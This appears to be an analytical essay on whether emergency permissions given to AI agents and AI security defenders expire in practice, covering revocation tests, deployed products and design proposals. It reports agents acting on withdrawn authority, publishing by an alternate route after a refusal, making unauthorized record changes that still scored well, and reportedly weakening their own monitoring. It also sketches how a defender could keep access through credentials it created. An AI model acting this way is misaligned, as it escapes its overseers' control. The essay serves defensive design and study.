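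Even a careful agent can't respond if its permission is withdrawn after its last decision. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it, but then carries it out without checking whether anything has changed in the meantime. When Santos-Grueiro made such changes in 23 runs, LangChain still carried out all 28 waiting actions without valid authority, and the model had no turn in which to stop them. He then added a check just before the tool runs, which refused all 28. Approval can still end after that check, so he also had the receiving service check again as it made each change. In a separate scripted test, this second check stopped three attempts, including one whose approval ended after the first check. As with people's access, the system that receives the request should make the final check.

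Agents may continue working after a refusal. In another experiment, agents repaired a program and tried to publish it after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. When the publishing service checked permissions, it refused all 12 attempts by GPT, Fable and Sonnet. In 11 cases the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission. The agents didn't have to think of this alternative themselves because it was in their instructions.

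Keeping track of revocations is also hard for a model that has only a summary of past events. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of cases based on Griffiths and Wade's question of whether a permission has an independent source. In both cases, everyone has the same permissions before the revocation, but after the same revocation an agent should lose its access in one case and keep it in the other.

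Four models that saw short summaries of events judged both halves of a pair correctly in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also told them whether the action was allowed, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. This supports keeping the record of grants outside the model and telling the model whether an action is allowed, instead of expecting it to work out its permissions from memory. It doesn't prove that the models reason badly, because the summaries had at most 256 tokens, or about 200 words, and could easily omit the deciding detail.

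### From test systems to deployed agents

There is some evidence that released products have the same weaknesses. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the agent did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with hidden extra instructions. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version. Thirteen of the notices concern a single product, OpenClaw, possibly because people examined it more closely. The notices also don't count all the approvals granted, so they can't show what share outlast their purpose.

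Laboratory tests can't supply that share either, because researchers chose which permissions the agents had, when those permissions should end and what the attacker would try. The tests can show that a saved approval can turn a blocked attack into a successful one, but how often this happens in ordinary use depends on how many agents have such approvals and how often someone attacks them. Anthropic's settings data partly answer the first question by showing how many users have saved a broad rule. They don't show how old the rules are or whether anyone still needs them, so the data can't be compared with GitGuardian's figures on forgotten keys.

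The usual measures of an agent's performance also wouldn't show whether it acts on expired permissions. Santos-Grueiro ran three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and withdrew the agent's authority just before the step that changes a customer's records. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in every run and still received full marks, because the official scoring checks only whether the final records are correct.

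Researchers have paid less attention to whether agents lose their permissions than to making agents remember. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry information from one session to the next, classified 435 works. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what permits that information to influence an action, and only 27 offered a way to undo the effects of bad stored information. Ding and colleagues treat these counts as estimates for the works they selected, not a census of the field. But they searched especially hard for research on control and recovery, so their selection probably doesn't explain the gap.

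The tests also leave out access that an agent passes on or creates while its permission is active, which is the kind of leftover access that would matter most for a defender AI. They checked whether an agent could reuse a permission after it should have ended, which corresponds to the use test. CreepScope's simulator gives an agent no way to pass its access on, and Portico's closure tests tried the old grant, not a new key the agent might have made while the grant was open. That omission may be minor for a coding agent that has edited two files. But a defender that can change accounts and network rules could pass all of these tests and still get back in through an account it created during the attack.

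## Would temporary powers given to a defender AI stay temporary?

Companies already sell AI defenders that isolate machines and disable accounts without waiting for approval. The makers put time limits on many of these actions, such as blocking a machine's connections for an hour, but the permission to take them is usually standing access, which stays in place. These products therefore provide little direct evidence about whether an operator could widen a defender's powers for one attack and then remove the added powers.

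### What deployed defenders can do

Microsoft Defender, a security product for organizations, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from devices, email and accounts, and uses several kinds of machine-learning model to assess whether an attack is under way. It then selects from a fixed list of responses. It can isolate a device from the network, disable a user's account, or "contain" a user, which blocks the account on protected devices without disabling it.

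The attack disruption feature is built in and doesn't need to be granted rights when an attack starts. According to Microsoft's setup guide, it disables accounts on a company's own network through the domain controller (the server that checks logins), using that server's built-in system account by default. Operators can set a group of devices to "semi" automation, but attack disruption still acts on those devices without approval. They can also exclude devices altogether, though Microsoft advises doing so only for a limited number.

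The list of responses has grown. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) explains that the feature launched in October 2023 with the power to contain devices and disable users, and that a preview in May 2026 added full isolation of workstations. Another preview, which Microsoft calls predictive shielding, restricts accounts and devices that the attacker hasn't reached yet but probably will. A company that approved the product in 2023 may now have a defender with more powers than it considered then. This resembles privilege creep, except that the powers accumulate through product updates instead of job changes.

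Darktrace, a British security company, sells a defender that can act alone or ask a person first. Operators can restrict it to certain hours, devices or events. A rule that lets it act alone every night is still a standing permission, because the permission renews each evening without a new decision. Darktrace reports that many customers start by confirming each action and switch to full autonomy within weeks. The company gives no figures and has an interest in customers making the switch, but experienced users of Claude Code also moved toward giving it more autonomy.

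A smaller product has something closer to an emergency grant. Triage Warden's *Agentic AI Response* describes four levels of autonomy. At the third, the AI handles most actions and people review those that affect protected targets. The fourth is an "emergency mode" that requires special authorization and lets the AI carry out every action. An operator who turned it on during an attack would later have to decide when to return to a lower level.

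Time limits are much more common on a defender's actions than on its powers. In one ransomware attack, Darktrace's defender blocked a device's unusual connections for five minutes, and only four files had been encrypted by then. Microsoft also offers temporary protection for systems with a known flaw until the organization installs a permanent fix.

| Action | How it ends |
|---|---|
| Darktrace blocks a device's connections | After a set time, such as five minutes or an hour |
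| Microsoft isolates a device | After a time limit, or when staff release it |
| Microsoft contains a user | The block is temporary, and staff can lift it |
| Microsoft disables a user's account | Staff enable the account again |
| Microsoft shields a system with a known flaw | The organization installs the fix |

These limits protect the business from a mistaken or overlong block. Microsoft says isolation ends automatically to prevent prolonged business impact. The defender can isolate the same machine again as soon as the first isolation ends, so the limits don't restrain it.

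### An eight-hour grant at hour eight

Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network at 10 p.m. The company's defender AI can normally only read logs and raise alarms. The operator gives it the right to isolate machines, reset credentials and change firewall rules, which control what traffic may pass. The grant expires at 6 a.m. By then the defender has isolated 40 laptops, reset 300 passwords and written 60 firewall rules. It has also issued a new key for a dormant service account to scan the isolated laptops.

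At six the access tool lists the grant as ended, so the grant passes the record test. It also passes the use test if the firewall and the login system check the defender's rights at every request. If they check only when a session opens, the defender can keep using those rights until its sessions close.

Orders that the defender gave before its grant expired could also take effect afterward. When Microsoft's defender tries to isolate a laptop that is switched off, the system keeps retrying for up to three days, according to trackr.live. If the company's system worked the same way, an order given at 5:59 a.m. could cut off an employee's laptop nearly three days after the grant expired, unless someone canceled the order.

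The grant does worst on the remnant test:

| What remains at 6 a.m. | Does it still give access? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 new passwords | Yes, if the defender chose or saw them | Each user sets another password |
| The dormant account's new key | Yes | Someone revokes the key |
| Firewall rules that let traffic in | Yes, to anyone who can use the opening | Someone deletes them, or they expire |
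| Firewall rules that block traffic | No | Someone deletes them, or they expire |
| 40 isolated laptops | No | Staff or a timer releases them |

The passwords matter most because someone who can reset a password and read the new one can log in as that user. At six the defender could have 300 more ways into the network than it had at ten, even though every right in the original grant has expired. The company can prevent this by having each user choose a new password on a page that the defender can't see. Expiry doesn't erase anything else the defender read or copied overnight.

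The isolated laptops and blocking rules give the defender no access, so by Griffiths and Wade's standard they count as work, which may stay, rather than authority. But once the grant expires, the defender can't undo them, so people have to. At three minutes for each of the 401 changes, the cleanup takes about 20 hours, or two and a half times as long as the grant. Some releases may also fail. As trackr.live notes, a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN can lose contact with Microsoft's service once isolated, and a script for forcing a release works only on Windows machines with certain updates. The quickest solution would be to give the defender its powers back for another day, so the first extension might be granted for cleanup rather than to fight the attack.

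Shutting the defender down at six wouldn't help with any of this. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers whose agents the company may stop, says that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions and that developers should review changes the agent has already made.

People may also come to depend on the defender. According to Microsoft, QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, relies on Microsoft's feature to handle the first five minutes of a serious incident. In one attack, the feature isolated a laptop 128 seconds after the first alert, without any action by staff. None of the three tests would detect this reliance, because it isn't a permission. But a team that no longer handles the first five minutes itself has a good reason to ask for the next grant, and perhaps a longer one.

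### The argument that the powers would persist

Nobody can be sure when an attack has ended, so at hour eight the operator has to decide whether to extend the defender's powers. The operator relies on evidence from the defender, and ending the powers looks riskier than extending them. All of this can happen with an obedient defender and a cautious operator. If the operator does decide to end the powers, the defender may also be able to interfere with its own removal, by accident or otherwise.

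**Attacks have no clear end.** Darktrace's *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (2026) describes a ransomware group's attack on a healthcare organization. The intruders probably gained access in mid-October 2025. They set up a hidden connection about a month later, copied data out in November and December, and encrypted the organization's files in January 2026. An 8-hour grant issued on the first day would have needed about 270 renewals to cover the whole attack.

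Quiet periods make the decision harder. Suppose the operator thinks there is an even chance that the intruder is still inside, and that the defender would detect a hidden intruder in any 8-hour term with probability *d*. If there are no false alarms and each term is independent, then after *n* quiet terms the odds that the intruder is still there are:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ to 1

In the earlier example of uneven costs, removing a defender's powers was worthwhile only once the chance of a continuing attack fell below 0.1 percent. Getting there takes this long:

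| Chance of detecting a hidden intruder per term | Quiet terms needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | A little over 3 days |
| 20% | 31 | About 10 days |
| 5% | 135 | 45 days |

Against a skilled intruder, an 8-hour grant could last 45 days without anyone making a careless decision. The ransomware case supports the premise that attacks can outlast any short grant, though it is a single case that Darktrace chose to publish. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

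However, the powers don't have to last as long as the attack. The defender can keep watching the network throughout and get the right to act only when it needs to isolate a particular machine. The operator would then have to judge whether that machine is compromised, which is a narrower question than whether the whole attack is over.

**The defender supplies the evidence.** In Microsoft's product, the same system detects the attack and responds to it. Microsoft reports a confidence level of at least 99 percent for containment actions and has its own experts review them, but most customers have no comparable source of evidence. If renewals depended on the defender's alarms, even an honest defender could keep its powers too long. Suppose it runs 50 independent checks, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm during a term with no intruder. At least one alarm would go off in about 39 percent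 of such terms (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and an operator who renewed after any alarm would extend the grant each time.

An attacker can also supply false evidence. According to a summary on daily.dev, a researcher at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, showed that fake signs of an attack could make Microsoft's defender disable accounts throughout an organization. False signals could plausibly also lead an operator to renew a grant, but nobody appears to have tested this.

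An operator can reduce the problem by basing renewals on evidence the defender can't write, such as data from a second company's sensors or the findings of human investigators. This evidence would improve renewal decisions but wouldn't settle them, because it can't prove that a network is free of intruders.

**Ending the powers looks riskier than extending them.** The ransomware case gives operators a reason to think so, but it doesn't show that longer permissions would have stopped the attack. Darktrace's defender blocked suspicious connections, but the blocks expired and the attack continued. Kelly (2026), the Darktrace analyst who wrote the account, describes a common problem in which time-limited measures run out or people respond too slowly. However, the defender's permission to act had not expired. The defender kept applying new blocks, but the intruders still encrypted the data.

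In another Darktrace case, the defender was waiting for human approval early in the morning, probably before the customer's staff were online. Darktrace detected hundreds of thousands of connections to the attackers' servers before someone removed the infected device, and argues that a fully autonomous defender would have prevented the attack. Microsoft warns staff that releasing a contained device too early could let an attacker resume. Vendors have good reason to publish cases in which more autonomy would have helped, but nobody seems to have collected cases in which a defender did harm because it kept its powers too long. Operators therefore see the first kind of case far more often than the second.

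 in which a defender did harm because it kept its powers too long, so operators see one side of the comparison far more often than the other.

The comparison changes if the operator can restore the powers quickly. A mistaken removal then costs only the damage done during the delay. Suppose removal has a 5 percent chance of being a mistake, the attack does $10,000 of damage for each minute the defender can't act, and restoring its powers takes *m* minutes:

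Average cost of removing = 0.05 × $10,000 × *m* = $500 × *m*

If keeping the powers costs $1,000 on average, as in the earlier example, removing them is better if the operator can restore them in under two minutes. If the only approver is asleep and takes two hours to respond, removal costs $60,000 on average, so extending the grant is better. The premise therefore holds for a company that needs a person's approval at night, but may fail for one that can restore powers automatically.

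**The defender can act on its own permissions.** If it can reset any credential, it can reset those of the people who approve renewals. If it can change firewall rules, it can change the ones that let the access tool reach the systems it manages, and it could block that connection by accident while containing an intruder. If the company relied on Vault to delete the defender's accounts, the deletions could then fail.

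In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were doing ordinary software work, and nothing in the report suggests that they extended their own access. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The report is evidence that an agent can misread the limits of its authority over safeguards, but it is an inference that a defender would misread the end date of its powers in the same way.

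Newer models may be less likely to do this. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that models sometimes recognize a test, which limits what such results show about real use. Astra also still received some flags, and even a low rate of misbehavior could matter for a defender that might take thousands of actions in a night.

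Operators can exclude the approvers' accounts, the access tool, its network route and the system clock from the defender's grant, so they don't have to rely on the model's restraint. The drawback is that the defender couldn't reach an intruder who took over an approver's account, and a person would have to deal with it.

### The argument that the powers would end

The opposing argument starts from the differences between software and people. An engineer repairing a server needs access for hours and would find it tiresome to request it for every command. A defender may need its rights for only a few seconds at a time. In the QNET attack, Microsoft's system took 102 seconds to decide what to do, another 14 to start the isolation and 12 to complete it. At 12 seconds each, isolating 40 laptops one after another would take 8 minutes. With a separate grant for each laptop, the right to isolate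 machines would be active for less than 2 percent of the eight hours.

Software can also repeat a request without getting frustrated, but the people who approve its requests can't keep up so easily. If the defender needed approval for each of its 401 changes, a request would arrive every 72 seconds all night. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after answering 50 or more questions, so the last approvals of the night might provide very little protection.

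Renewing powers with little effort therefore requires an automatic rule that the defender can't control. For example, a separate program could grant the right to isolate one workstation for one minute when two independent sensors raise an alarm. It could refuse requests that affect approvers' accounts, and pause after 50 grants in an hour until a person has reviewed them.

Strict limits can also get in the way of the work, as they did for the coding agents that failed about a quarter of their tasks under Portico. Until someone tests such limits on defenders, we won't know how many intruders would escape because the defender was waiting to regain a right it had just lost.

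Microsoft logs its defender's actions in a table that customers can search, and a status column, available in preview, shows which restrictions are still active. Microsoft added the column because ongoing and expired actions are hard to track in large organizations, and its older list of past actions doesn't show their current status. A company could keep a similar list of every key, password and rule a defender creates, which would make the remnant test far easier than it was for the engineer's forgotten login key.

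Some evidence suggests that logs would reveal a defender exceeding its powers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. The catalogue predates OpenAI's October report, which weakens that conclusion.

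Someone also has to act on what the logs show. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27 and that the company failed to act on several warning signs. If a leading AI company can fail to act on such warnings, a company with a small security team probably can too.

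The best-supported part of the argument is that the resource can end access without the AI's consent, as the publishing service did in Santos-Grueiro's tests. An operator can also shut down the copy of the program that held the grant. Kubernetes, for example, rejects a token once the copy it was issued to no longer exists. Employers have no equivalent for staff, who stay in their jobs and still remember the password.

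On balance, a well-designed grant to a defender should end on time more reliably than a person's emergency access does. But this applies to credentials the defender created only if the operator recorded them or gave them end dates. The operator could also decide, after several bad nights, to make the powers permanent, which would give the defender standing access even though every temporary grant had expired correctly.

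### Proposals for limiting delegated power

AI safety researchers have proposed limits that would apply to defenders, though mostly as part of wider work on delegation. Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that people should match an AI's authority and supervision to the task. They want stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, than on those that are easy to reverse. On that view, a defender could use isolation fairly freely because staff can lift it, but would have much less freedom to reset credentials, since a reset can give the defender access that outlasts the grant.

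Tomašev and colleagues suggest using fixed checkpoints in stable conditions and having people step in as problems arise in highly uncertain ones. An attack is highly uncertain, which is a reason not to rely on the eight-hour limit alone. The limit is still worth keeping, because the people who are supposed to step in may be asleep or miss the warning.

They also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions an AI will carry out without questioning them. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and ask a person about it. That would address the kind of misreading OpenAI reported, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission. But questions take time, and a defender that asked too many during an attack would lose the speed its operator wanted when widening its powers.

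Surapani and colleagues put more weight on the system around the AI. They argue that people should be able to trace each action to the person who authorized it, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. They name enforcement at the moment an agent acts as one of the main unsolved problems. In theory, such enforcement also offers the strongest case that temporary powers would revert. According to its safety overview, OpenAI treats the alignment of its models as "the primary lever" and is adding monitoring broadly. The approaches are compatible, but if the model misunderstood its instructions, only enforcement by the resource being accessed would end a grant on time.

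### When reversion is likely

A defender's powers are most likely to end on time if each grant covers one short action and the system receiving the request enforces the limit. The isolation at QNET took seconds, and the publishing service's refusals worked whether or not the agents treated their permission as over. The powers are also more likely to end on time if the defender can choose only from a fixed list of actions, like Microsoft's, because it has fewer ways to create new access for itself.

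Anything the defender creates should have its own end date from the start. Darktrace's five-minute and one-hour blocks show that this is practical for network restrictions. GitGuardian retested leaked keys and found that those without end dates were much less likely to stop working. Renewals should depend on a fact that the defender doesn't control, as renewing a website certificate depends on a check of who controls the domain.

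A defender AI's powers are unlikely to stay temporary if they end only when somebody declares the attack over. CBP contractors' accounts stayed open for weeks because their departures were reported late, and it is far easier to tell that a contractor has left than that an intruder has. The powers are also unlikely to stay temporary if the defender can reset the approvers' credentials or block the route that the access tool uses, since Vault stops trying to revoke access to accounts it can't reach.

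If the operator makes a defender's normal permissions too narrow for its everyday work, the emergency grant may become routine, as overrides did at Sørlandet hospital. An eight-hour limit, based on the length of a human shift, may also be far longer than the defender needs.
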